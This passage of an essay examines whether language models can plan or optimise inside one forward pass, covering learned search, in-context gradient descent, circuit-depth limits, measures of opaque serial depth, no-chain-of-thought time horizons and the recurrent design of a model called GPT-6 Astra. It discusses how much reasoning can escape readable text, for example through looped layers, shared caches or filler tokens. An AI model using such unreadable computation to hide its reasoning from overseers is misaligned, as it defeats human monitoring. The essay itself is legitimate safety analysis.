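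The most complete search inside a forward pass is in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018). The network imitates Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search AlphaGo used, on Sokoban puzzles. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the tree down to a position the network hasn't examined yet. The network encodes that new position as a vector and uses that vector to update the vectors of the positions it passed on the way. After the last simulation, it chooses a move from the current position's vector. Guez and colleagues supplied the order of these operations and an exact simulator of Sokoban's rules, and trained the network on moves from a conventional tree search that ran about 2,000 simulations per move. The network learned how to evaluate positions, what to record about them, how to combine the records and which branches to explore.

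With 25 simulations per move, the network solved about 84% of levels. A conventional tree search with a learned evaluation function solved about 30% with the same number of simulations, and needed twenty times as many to match the network. Adding a learned ranking of moves raised the tree search's score to about 65%. An otherwise identical network trained with a sham simulator, in which actions changed nothing, did worse than the original. This is good evidence that the original network used the simulated futures.

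Although this network's computation can be described as one forward pass, it differs from an ordinary transformer because each simulation determines which computations come next, so the software assembles the network while it runs. A transformer's layers are fixed before it sees the input. To get a similar effect, it would probably have to use attention or reserve space for branches that might turn out not to matter.

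### Transformers that learned to optimise

In all these cases, people designed the network to plan. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) instead trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence, then looked for optimisation inside them. In the simplest task, each item is a vector $s_t$, and a matrix $W^*$ turns each vector into the next, with a little noise. The researchers drew a new random matrix for every sequence, so memorising one did not help, and the network had to infer the matrix from the sequence itself.

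A statistician would solve this by looking for the matrix $\Phi$ that best fits the steps seen so far, meaning the one that minimises

$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \big\| s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \big\|^2 .$$

Gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks, can find it step by step. From a first guess $\Phi_0$, one step of size $\eta$ changes the prediction for the next item to

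$$\Phi_1 s_t = \Phi_0 s_t + \eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \big(s_{t'+1} - \Phi_0 s_{t'}\big)\,\big(s_{t'}^{\top} s_t\big).$$

The first bracket in the sum is the old guess's error at an earlier point in the sequence. The second is a single number that measures how closely the earlier vector resembles the present one. So the step adds up past errors, weighted by resemblance. Attention also adds up information from earlier tokens, weighted by a relevance score, and von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of linear attention with suitable weights computes exactly this step. Linear attention is a simplified form that uses the scores directly without turning them into proportions. The proof also requires each token to contain the previous vector as well as its own. The layer's weights stay fixed throughout, and the fitted rule exists only in the activations.

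Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4 and the hidden rule is doubling, so the correct next number is 8. With $\Phi_0 = 0$, every initial prediction is zero, so the past errors are 2 and 4. The resemblance scores are 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × 4 = 8. If $\eta$ is 0.1, the new prediction is 0.1 × (2 × 4 + 4 × 8) = 4. Two more steps of gradient descent would raise it to 6 and then 7, approaching 8.

Stacking several of these layers doesn't reproduce the further steps exactly, because each earlier token can attend only to the part of the sequence before it. For deeper networks, von Oswald and colleagues found a better construction, in which most layers rescale the current input before a single gradient step. In the example, the right rescaling divides 4 by 1² + 2² = 5, which gives 0.8. A single step with $\eta = 1$ then gives (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) × 0.8 = 8. With vectors, this division becomes a matrix inversion,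 which the layers approximate more closely as their number grows.

The trained networks closely resembled these constructions. A single layer of linear attention learned almost exactly the weights of the one-step construction. The researchers then trained standard transformers with MLPs, ordinary attention and up to seven layers, giving them one vector per token. The first layer learned to copy the previous vector into the current token, as the theory requires, and a probe could recover it there almost perfectly. In later layers, probes recovered both the rescaled input and the upcoming vector, with accuracy improving at each layer and with longer sequences. Networks with three and seven layers also made almost the same errors as three and seven steps of the theoretical algorithm, which the researchers had tuned for accuracy, not for resemblance to the networks. Results were similar on harder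 tasks, where the network received only part of the system's state or the rule was nonlinear.

The evidence is strongest for the single layer, since anyone can read the algorithm off its weights. The evidence for the full transformers is less direct, because it comes from probes and matching error rates, and two different algorithms can make equally large errors. The researchers strengthened this evidence by replacing one ordinary attention layer at a time with a linear one trained to imitate it. When the vectors had enough dimensions, this made little difference in any layer after the first. A network that worked by finding the most similar earlier item and copying what followed it should have performed worse, because that method needs sharply selective attention.

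Researchers dispute whether large language models learn from the examples in their prompts in the same way. The main rival explanation is a copying mechanism of this kind, the induction head, which earlier research had linked to such learning in models trained on ordinary text. Both explanations start with a layer that links neighbouring tokens, so finding that layer in a language model doesn't show which is right. Von Oswald and colleagues support their account by noting that their small networks can get worse over the first few examples before improving, as large models are known to do. They acknowledge that their sequences are far from language, which is discrete and deeply hierarchical, and that the phenomenon needs more study outside their controlled setting.

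The choice of task also matters. Each sequence follows a new rule, so memorisation is useless, whereas a model of ordinary text gains a lot from memorised facts and phrases. Fitting a matrix is the natural way to predict these sequences, but text has no obvious equivalent. I would be cautious about generalising from these networks to chatbots, but they do show that ordinary training can put an optimisation process inside a forward pass. This process minimises its prediction error on the sequence so far, which may or may not make it a worrying kind of mesa-optimiser.

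### How much search a good evaluator needs

A chess network wouldn't need room for 810,000 lines if it could judge positions well enough without them. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft argued that a little search helps a lot, citing Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. The paper studies Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect their own two sides of the board.

Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo that learns entirely by playing against itself. The largest had only eight layers, which had seemed to Garfinkel far too few for planning. On the 9-by-9 board, Jones varied the size of the tree search from 1 to 512 positions per move. For every tenfold increase in training computation, the search could be about fifteen times smaller with no loss of strength. This held down to a search of one position, where the program does no lookahead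 outside the network. At that rate, about 34 times as much training computation could replace a 64-position search.

The result initially surprised Jones, who had expected improving play through search to take much less computation than improving it through training. He came to think that a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions across every position that might come up.

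However, these networks learned from games in which a 64-position search chose the moves. The extra training computation therefore went into a great many searches, whose results the networks learned from. The exchange rate mostly measures how efficiently a network can amortise search, and it comes from one game on a small board.

In other problems, the benefit of searching further ahead varies. In the Atari games, most of TreeQN's advantage came from looking a single step ahead. In Seaquest, for example, it scored 9,302 with one step and 8,241 with two, while the network without a tree scored 3,465. Deac and colleagues found no further benefit from looking more than four steps ahead in any environment they studied. But in Sokoban more simulations generally helped, and in a large maze a short search may not help at all, as in the corridor after two rounds. The difference probably depends on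 how well a network can judge a position without searching. A Hex position offers many clues about who is winning, but the entrance to a dead end can look like any other corridor.

Good judgement can make an internal search easier to fit into a network, even where it can't replace the search. If a network's judgement narrows 30 legal moves to three at every turn, looking four half-moves ahead means examining 81 lines instead of 810,000.

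## How many sequential steps fit into one pass

Good judgement can narrow a search, but some of the search's steps still have to happen in order. A chess player has to know which position a line leads to before judging it. An ordinary transformer goes through each layer once per pass, which fixes the number of steps that can build on one another. Any plan it forms within a pass has to be worked out within that number of steps.

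The number of layers is a poor guide to how many steps of a computation fit into one pass. A network can reduce some eight-step chains to three steps by doing extra work in parallel, but it can hardly shorten others.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists approach this question with circuits, which are networks of simple gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if enough of them are 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve at one fixed depth, however long the input gets, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

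William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, depending on the assumptions, the equivalent circuit has either constant depth or a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

TC0 includes multiplying long numbers and sorting lists, but it probably excludes some tasks that look easy. Suppose someone shuffles five cups, two at a time, and calls out each swap. A person can work out the final order by following the swaps one by one, but most theorists believe that TC0 circuits cannot do this for lists of swaps of every length.

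A model can get past this limit by writing out its reasoning. If it writes down the order of the cups after each swap, the next pass has only one more swap to work out. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a transformer can solve any problem an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time, if it can write enough intermediate tokens.

These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. For a list of 30 swaps, a large enough network of modest depth can always compute the result, and the theorems don't give the length at which a 60-layer model would start to fail. They make it very unlikely that one pass could plan arbitrarily far ahead on every problem, but they don't rule out a pass that plans ten moves ahead.

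### Following eight links in three rounds

Suppose nine boxes, A to I, each contain the name of the next. Someone who starts at A and opens one box at a time needs eight steps to reach I. The boxes could instead all update at once. In each round, every box replaces the name it holds with the name in the box it points to. After one round, A points to C and C to E. After two, A points to E and E to I. After three, A points to I.

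Computer scientists call this path doubling or pointer jumping. Each round doubles the distance covered, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 links. Attention suits this method because each token can look up the token it points to and copy what it finds there. In a language model, though, a token can use only what comes before it, so the order of the text matters. If the links appear in an awkward order, the last tokens have to follow more of the chain themselves.

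The same approach can help with the cups. The first round combines each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, the next combines pairs of those rearrangements, and ten rounds are enough for a thousand swaps. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, so this doesn't contradict the theorists' conjecture, but it grows so slowly that the limit might never affect a real model on lists of realistic length.

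Doubling also works for finding routes. Let $d_k(s,t)$ be the length of the shortest route from $s$ to $t$ that takes at most $k$ steps. Any route of up to $2k$ steps has a midpoint $m$, so

$$d_{2k}(s,t) = \min_m \big[\, d_k(s,m) + d_k(m,t) \,\big].$$

The 5,000-layer network of Wang and colleagues planned 1,800 steps ahead in a maze of 100 by 100 cells. Doubling would cover that distance in 11 rounds. But the network would need a value for each of the 100 million pairs of cells, instead of one for each of the 10,000 cells, and it would have to try 10,000 midpoints for each pair. That comes to a trillion sums per round, so the network could be much shallower but would have to be far wider.

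The shortcut works only if the result of each move is guaranteed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 paper by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on Markov decision processes, planning problems in which chance can affect what an action does. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically can't solve these problems in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this to suggest that it would be hard for a network of limited depth to do much planning in one pass.

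Chains of remembered facts are hard to speed up by doubling for another reason. All the facts are available from the start, but a model asked for the capital of the country where some painter was born can't select the right capital until it has identified the country. To work ahead, it would have to look up the capital of every country. An ordinary transformer also has to retrieve the second fact in a higher layer than the first. If the weights that store the capital are at layer 20 and the country is only identified at layer 30, the computation has already passed the weights it needs.

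Because path doubling is possible, we can't infer the length of a model's plans from its number of layers. Training may or may not find path doubling where it would help.

### Counting gates instead of layers

A layer isn't a very precise unit of depth. Attention does more than a weighted sum, and engineers could count the rescaling between operations as a layer or leave it out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore measure depth with a circuit, in which a gate can add, multiply or compare two numbers, or apply a function to one. Gates that don't depend on each other's results run at the same time. A sum of $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps, because the circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, until one number remains.

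The depth of a network is the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Without the size limit, every network would count as shallow, because a giant lookup table could compute the same function. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't go through anything a person can read. A person can read each token an ordinary language model writes, so the model's opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass.

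The small network described earlier, with one input, two layers of four units and one output, takes nine sequential steps. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by its weight and then replaces a negative result with zero, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer takes four steps, one to multiply its four inputs by their weights in parallel, two to add the products in pairs, and one to replace a negative result with zero. The output takes three steps, one for the products and two for the sum.

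Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is generally intractable, so researchers count the steps in a circuit they know and treat the result as an upper bound. For the largest model in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues arrive at

$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this gives 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps.

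Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a variant. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single gate and cap the circuit at $10^{26}$ gates. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ numbers per token and a text of $S$ tokens, their measure is roughly

$$L \cdot \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big).$$

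The brackets mean rounding up. Gemma 3 1B, which has about a billion weights, has 26 layers, 1,152 numbers per token and a maximum of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 from a more careful count that accounts for most layers attending only to the last 512 tokens. Under the rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the same model has a depth of up to 4,490, so depths are comparable only if they were counted by the same rules.

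The more important difference is in what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this partly to judgement. Sheffield and colleagues call their measure natural-language-rooted node-separated depth, or NLS depth, and stop the count only at outputs that meet several conditions. Training must first have taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point. Developers must not have added outputs without that origin, like vectors or invented tokens, or changed the model so that it treats its words as a code for some other kind of data. A developer can check all this before training begins. The drawback is that a chain of thought still counts as readable if later training happens to turn it into gibberish.

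By this measure, depth has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues find that no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps, and they estimate that depth would double only every three to four years if current scaling trends continued. They also found a flaw in the measure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has an unusually high figure because every layer runs two long normalisation routines on just 16 numbers. These add about 12,200 steps over 61 layers, but a routine with so few inputs and no learned weights is unlikely to contain a plan. Long sequential reasoning requires a long chain of steps, but it also depends on what those steps compute.

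### The same model at 23,571 or 608,016

The count can depend more on what is judged readable than on anything else. DiffusionGemma, a new kind of Google model, is an example. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares it with ordinary Gemma 4 models. DiffusionGemma writes text by diffusion, starting with a block of random tokens and revising the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position, which can represent a mixture of several candidate tokens.

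| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 8,978 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10,886 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13,750 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read what passes between revisions | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma, an adaptation of the 26B model, has 1.1 times that model's depth if the vectors are readable and 28.6 times if they aren't. The higher figure assumes all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

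To test which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues cut each vector down to a few probable tokens. The model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science questions when they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%. With the 3% cutoff, most of the tokens they kept were guesses at the final text. This is decent evidence for the lower figure in this model. Sheffield and colleagues would still class the model as deep, because its training didn't tie the vectors to human language from the start, and they doubt that methods for reading such vectors will keep up as models grow.

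The table also shows a surprising difference between the 26B model and the larger 31B one: the 26B model's estimated depth is about 1.5 times as great. The 26B model is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had tentatively concluded that such models are shallower. These estimates come from an automatic calculator that overestimated the depth of Gemma 3 by about 28%, so differences between designs may partly reflect how engineers wrote the code.

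### A hundred steps a second

A commenter on Carlsmith's draft put human thought at roughly 100 sequential steps per second. At that rate, ten seconds of thinking takes about 1,000 steps, far more than the number of layers in any current model.

At about 100 serial steps per second of thought, the equivalent length of a forward pass depends on what counts as a step. GPT-3 has 96 layers, which would correspond to about one second. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites Fabien Roger's estimate that a pass through GPT-3 involves about 400 serial operations, which would correspond to four seconds. Redwood's formula gives GPT-3 a depth of about 8,000, or 80 seconds.

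The middle figure, four seconds, is probably the fairest. A neuron can combine thousands of incoming signals before it fires, so it does more in one step than a gate with two inputs, and Roger's count of about four operations per layer seems closer to what a neuron does. But four seconds is only a rough equivalent, because people can think in parallel to some extent, and nobody knows how much of their sequential thinking a wider system could compress by something like path doubling.

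### What models solve when they must answer at once

Depth measures how many sequential steps an architecture has room for. To find out how models use that room, researchers forbid written reasoning and see which problems the models can still solve. The essay *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes the most extensive set of tests so far, from the June 2026 paper *Think Fast*. In 31 of the benchmarks, the model has to answer with a single token, so it must solve the whole problem in one pass. They include arithmetic, school exams, competition mathematics, chess puzzles and sudoku.

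For each task, the researchers have an estimate of how long a person would need. They then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures, which amounts to

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of solving a task that takes a person time $t$, and $b$ determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the model's no-CoT time horizon.

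GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Until then, horizons had doubled roughly once a year. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* cites the median forecast in *Think Fast* that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, seems to have reached that point several years early, but no single number describes its performance very well. It scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which were too easy for it, yet failed most of the puzzles in some others, even though those puzzles take people only a minute or two. As a result, the fitted curve is almost flat, with $h$ at 2.5 hours and $b$ at 0.28. It implies a 22% chance of solving, in one pass, a problem that takes a person 250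 hours, but a success rate below 80% on tasks longer than one minute.

To get a more plausible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimated horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour, and they think the true value is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes instead. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes, using only mathematics tasks.

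One commenter objected that the upper end of the interval comes almost entirely from the assumed failures. Nobody had tested Astra on those tasks, and the existing results suggest it might well solve half of those that take two to four hours. The commenter would have preferred to conclude that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that any horizon it did have would be somewhere above 8 minutes. That seems right, since the researchers' median estimate ranges from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours depending on the assumptions.

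The raw scores are better evidence that something changed. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 benchmarks. Six of the 37 have longer answers. Scores rose from 34% to 78% on chess puzzles, from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics, and from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual pattern puzzles. Sudoku scores rose only from 25% to 31%.

A model with a 20-minute horizon may still do less than 20 minutes' worth of sequential thinking, because people spend much of their time on things that a transformer can do in parallel, such as reading a long document, or can skip because it remembers the answer. Astra's horizon is over an hour on one benchmark that involves monitoring another AI agent's actions, but about 30 seconds or less on KenKen, a number puzzle with little to read and a lot to work out.

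An experiment with filler tokens also points to parallel computation. Researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, giving the model more tokens to compute on but no new information. Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points. In an ordinary transformer, extra tokens add room for parallel computation but no layers, so a lack of that room must have limited the model on some of these problems. The benefit was not general, since small amounts of filler lowered the score on a benchmark about strategic scheming.

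### Chains of facts

Questions that require several facts in a row are a better test of serial depth, because the model can't easily look up the later facts in advance. Subramani wrote 24 prompts, mostly of this kind, and gave each one at least 20 times to OpenAI's Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The instructions were to answer immediately, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 trials per model.

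In one set of questions, the answer is the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and the questions differ in how they identify that city. The easiest version names it as Belgrade, while the others describe it as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, on the longest river through Ulm, or on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace.

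| Starting point | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. Subramani at first suspected that OpenAI's training data contained the problems behind Astra's long time horizon, but that can't explain Astra's success on questions Subramani had just made up.

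The numbers are rough. A score of 20% is four correct answers in twenty trials, and a model that guessed the length of a surname would get about three, since most surnames have between four and ten letters. The model may also have stored some of the links together as a single fact, such as that Einstein's birthplace is on the Danube. Subramani accepts that Astra may sometimes skip steps but considers it unlikely for most of the questions. The 70% for the Danube is hard to explain by guessing, and the steady decline as the chain gets longer is what we would expect from a model that runs out of steps.

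These results also show that a time horizon is a poor indicator of depth. Subramani thinks a person who knew the relevant facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes. Astra can solve mathematics problems that take people far longer, but it usually fails the longest of these chains. Both models also failed every attempt at a short letter cipher.

### Recurrent depth

The jump may have an architectural cause. In early September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. Such a model sends tokens through the same block of layers several times before it produces any text (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*). This loop lets a model of a given size do more computation.

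Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built such a model with 3.5 billion weights. They could choose the number of repetitions after training, and more repetitions made the model considerably better, especially at mathematics and coding. The Information described OpenAI's approach as similar.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several colleagues made similar statements and said OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more details later but didn't give the number of loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four, assuming the block is somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

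Kahn writes that part of a looped model's chain of thought no longer appears in natural language. Sebastian Raschka disputes this description. Repeating layers adds hidden computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do, and doesn't by itself suppress the written reasoning. A model that does more computation per token may need to write less, but Raschka points out that a larger model without loops would have the same advantage. Raschka is right about the architecture, so the amount of depth matters more than whether it comes from a loop.

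A factor of two may not be small. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Sheffield and colleagues consider it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. The essay on Astra's architecture, whose author worked on *Think Fast*, adds that open-weight models with twice the horizon had only 1.3 times as many layers. If that relation held exactly, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six, from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to 19. Tripling the depth would give 55 minutes.

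The striking agreement with Astra's estimated range is weak evidence. The 1.3 figure comes from a comparison that has several confounding factors, and according to the essay, a repeated layer probably adds less than a new one. Astra also differs from GPT-5.5 in its training and probably in its size. Still, the calculation shows that Pachocki's statement and a large jump in unwritten reasoning can both be true.

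Subramani suspects that looping especially helps a model connect chains of facts. A model that identifies the country on its first trip through the block can retrieve the capital on the second, even if the weights that store capitals are near the start of the block. The block's output also carries much more information back to the start than a written token could. If Subramani is right, two models of equal depth could differ a good deal in how many facts they can connect. According to Subramani, OpenAI's researchers attribute the improvement to a more intelligent model, but Subramani thinks this doesn't explain it, because something specific must have allowed the extra steps. Nobody has published the obvious test of running Astra with different numbers of loops and measuring how far along the chains it gets.

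Researchers also disagree about how low a depth limit must be to be meaningful. Roger proposed that a model relies primarily on text if no hidden chain exceeds 100,000 serial operations, which would allow 250 passes through GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, who has consulted specialists in circuit complexity, considers such limits far too generous. He says the specialists agree that bounding a circuit's depth achieves little unless the bound is very low, and he calls a depth in the hundreds a fake bound. Path doubling helps explain why, since a few dozen well-used rounds can follow a very long path.

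### Whether a looped pass is still one pass

A looped pass with a fixed number of loops counts as a single pass here. A block of 32 layers that runs twice computes the same thing as a stack of 64 layers whose upper half copies the weights of the lower half. In both cases, the model produces no text between the two halves. Tamar and colleagues' value iteration networks had the same structure.

The loop removes one obstacle to search, because training has to build an evaluation procedure only once, even if the network uses it several times in sequence.

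An adjustable number of loops makes a bigger difference. Garfinkel denied that a network without tree search plans, mainly because it can't use extra time to improve a decision. The model built by Geiping and colleagues can. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, therefore asked whether Astra has a "dial" that OpenAI has set low and could easily turn up. The published accounts mention no public answer from OpenAI. Geiping and colleagues trained their model with an average of 32 loops and ran it with up to 64, but larger looped models have used only two or four. These counts should be treated with some caution because the essay on Astra's architecture took them from a language model's summary. They suggest that many loops may not be worthwhile at scale, though nobody seems to have tested this on a frontier model.

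If a looped model shares its cache between loops, hidden computation can continue from one pass to the next, although each token still takes one pass of limited length. A looped model can prevent this by storing a separate set of results for each loop, which keeps the ordinary rule that a token never reads results from its own layer or above. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues also proposed letting different loops share stored results. A token on its first loop could then read what the previous token had computed on its last. With four loops per token, a hidden chain could run through 400 loops over a hundred tokens, even if the tokens were meaningless filler. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that the depth of such a model would grow in proportion to the length of the text. Pachocki's public statement did not cover how Astra's cache works.

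## Whether training finds such computations

A deep enough network has room for a planner, but gradient descent has to reach the planner's weights in small steps. If every half-built version does no better than guessing, nothing pushes training towards the finished planner, even if it would score perfectly.

Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability. Training can reach an algorithm only along a path of networks that improve more or less steadily. They thought this might be a serious obstacle for learned optimisers, since much of such an algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. But they also gave two reasons why training might favour search on some tasks.

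### The 2019 case for learned search

One reason is that search copes well with variety. Training has to find heuristics that work in every situation the network might meet, but a network that searches only has to solve the situation in front of it. Hubinger and colleagues put this in a small model. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit means halving the set of remaining candidates. Training can supply $P$ bits in total, and the environment contains $N$ situations that each need a completely different policy. Building a network that contributes $x$ bits of its own in each situation costs training $f(x)$ bits, and the rest goes into heuristics, spread over all $N$ situations. The best amount of internal search is then

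$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right].$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and, for illustration, $f(x) = x^2$. The best choice is then $x = N/2$, at least for the values of $N$ below.

| Situations | Bits per situation, heuristics only | Bits per situation, with the best amount of search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 500.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 55 |
| 60 | 16.7 | 31.7 |

Search adds little to the total with two situations but nearly doubles it with 60. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions, and the result depends heavily on $f$. If search takes a hundred times as much optimisation to build, the best total for 60 situations is 16.8 bits, barely more than heuristics achieve alone.

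Their other reason is compression. A procedure for solving any maze can be much shorter than a list of every turn through one long maze. Training tends to favour simple solutions, partly because a network has limited room and partly because developers often penalise large weights. It might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if the network is only ever trained on one maze.

But the shortest procedure is often slow to run. Hubinger and colleagues expected a limit on running time to push training towards heuristics, and they conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimiser. A forward pass has a strict limit on sequential steps, so their argument for search is weakest in this kind of setting.

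### Genes and weights

*Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* argues, in effect, that $f$ is enormous for a feedforward network. Evolution is the usual precedent for mesa-optimisation, because natural selection optimised genes for reproduction and produced people, who optimise for other things, but the essay argues that this precedent is misleading. Cells can use one gene to make the same protein many times over a lifetime, and a neuron that the gene helps to build can fire repeatedly. A single mutation can therefore add a structure that keeps acting on its surroundings, which already amounts to a loop. A weight acts only once per pass, so it has no comparable way to start a loop.

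The essay also uses this point against the argument from compression. A loop is short in a programming language because the programmer writes the repeated part once, but a feedforward network needs a new copy for every round. An algorithm that fits on half a page may therefore take up much of a network. The essay adds that the 2018 research cited by Hubinger and colleagues found a preference for simple mappings from inputs to outputs. This preference doesn't depend on how a network computes the mapping, so it can't favour a tree search over a lookup table that makes the same moves.

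The criticism of the 2018 evidence seems right, and it removes one of the main supports for the argument from compression. The point about copies is weaker, because ten copies of a short procedure may still take less room than the heuristics needed to replace them. Tamar and colleagues' planning network also worked on most maps when each round had its own weights, though it needed more data, so copies make search harder to learn but don't rule it out.

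Gradient descent changes all the weights together, not one at a time as the essay claims when it argues that a coordinated loop would be a big coincidence. However, it calculates the benefit of each change as if the other weights stayed fixed, so it doesn't strengthen a component that helps only once another exists. But the rounds of a search often help individually. In the corridor example, one round of value iteration gives the right move in the square next to the reward, and a second round gives it one square further away. Each round improves the score, so training can add them one after another.

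The essay's author stopped writing it after finding research on in-context gradient descent that seemed to refute the argument, but later decided that results from simplified one-layer transformers on special problems did not refute it. A reader proposed an explanation that fits the case for adding rounds one by one. Attention is already close to a single step of gradient descent, so a layer needs little adjustment to perform one, and training will reinforce that step if it reduces the error, whatever the other layers do. The reader added that most other optimisation algorithms might still be prohibitively hard to find. The argument from genes and weights is therefore strongest against algorithms whose steps are very different from what a layer already does, or whose early steps bring no benefit.

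The argument is also much weaker for recurrent networks and transformers with recurrent depth, though training still has to find a step that is useful to repeat. The essay concedes this in a footnote, which expresses more worry about networks with loops. This looked like a minor exception when the essay appeared, but it matters more if frontier models now use recurrent depth.

### Layers spent on heuristics

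*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that even if gradient descent could build a clean search algorithm, it would usually find a better use for the layers. A network that used each of its few dozen layers for one step of tree search would examine only a few dozen positions, and it would probably play worse than a network with good heuristics. A network can also compute many things in the same layer, so the essay predicts stacked heuristics rather than one procedure repeated from layer to layer.

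The essay makes several testable predictions. One concerns the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. The standard method, dynamic programming, builds a table of the best value for each smaller limit and reuses these values for larger ones. The essay predicts that a network trained on small knapsack problems won't rediscover this method or the obvious recursive one, and that networks trained on mazes or chess won't apply the same procedure repeatedly either. It also predicts that a language model such as GPT-3 will use different internal circuits to suggest moves in chess and in Go, although one tree search could handle both games.

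One reader objected to the claim about space. Networks can use superposition, storing more features than they have numbers for by letting the features overlap. The reader argued that if this makes room for many things at once, it also makes room for a copy of a search step in every layer, especially if the same search helps with many tasks. The essay's writers replied that copying a layer still seemed less efficient than using it for something else, but that they were very uncertain. Superposition probably leaves room for the copies. But it also leaves room for extra heuristics, so the objection shows only that lack of space wouldn't prevent search.

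Another reader expected dynamic programming to appear in networks with more layers than the knapsack's maximum weight. One of the essay's authors said finding it would change their view of mesa-optimisation quite a bit. The essay's prediction is most convincing for tasks on which heuristics work well, because heuristics help from the start of training. Testing whether gradient descent can discover a multi-step plan at all requires a task on which heuristics are useless.

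### A graph without clues

Star graphs provide such a task. Several arms of equal length run outwards from a centre. The model receives the connections in random order, the centre, and a target at the end of one arm, and it has to choose the first step towards the target. In this small example, the centre is 4 and the target is 3:

```
      7 --- 2 --- 9
     /
    4 --- 8 --- 6 --- 0
     \
      1 --- 5 --- 3
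```

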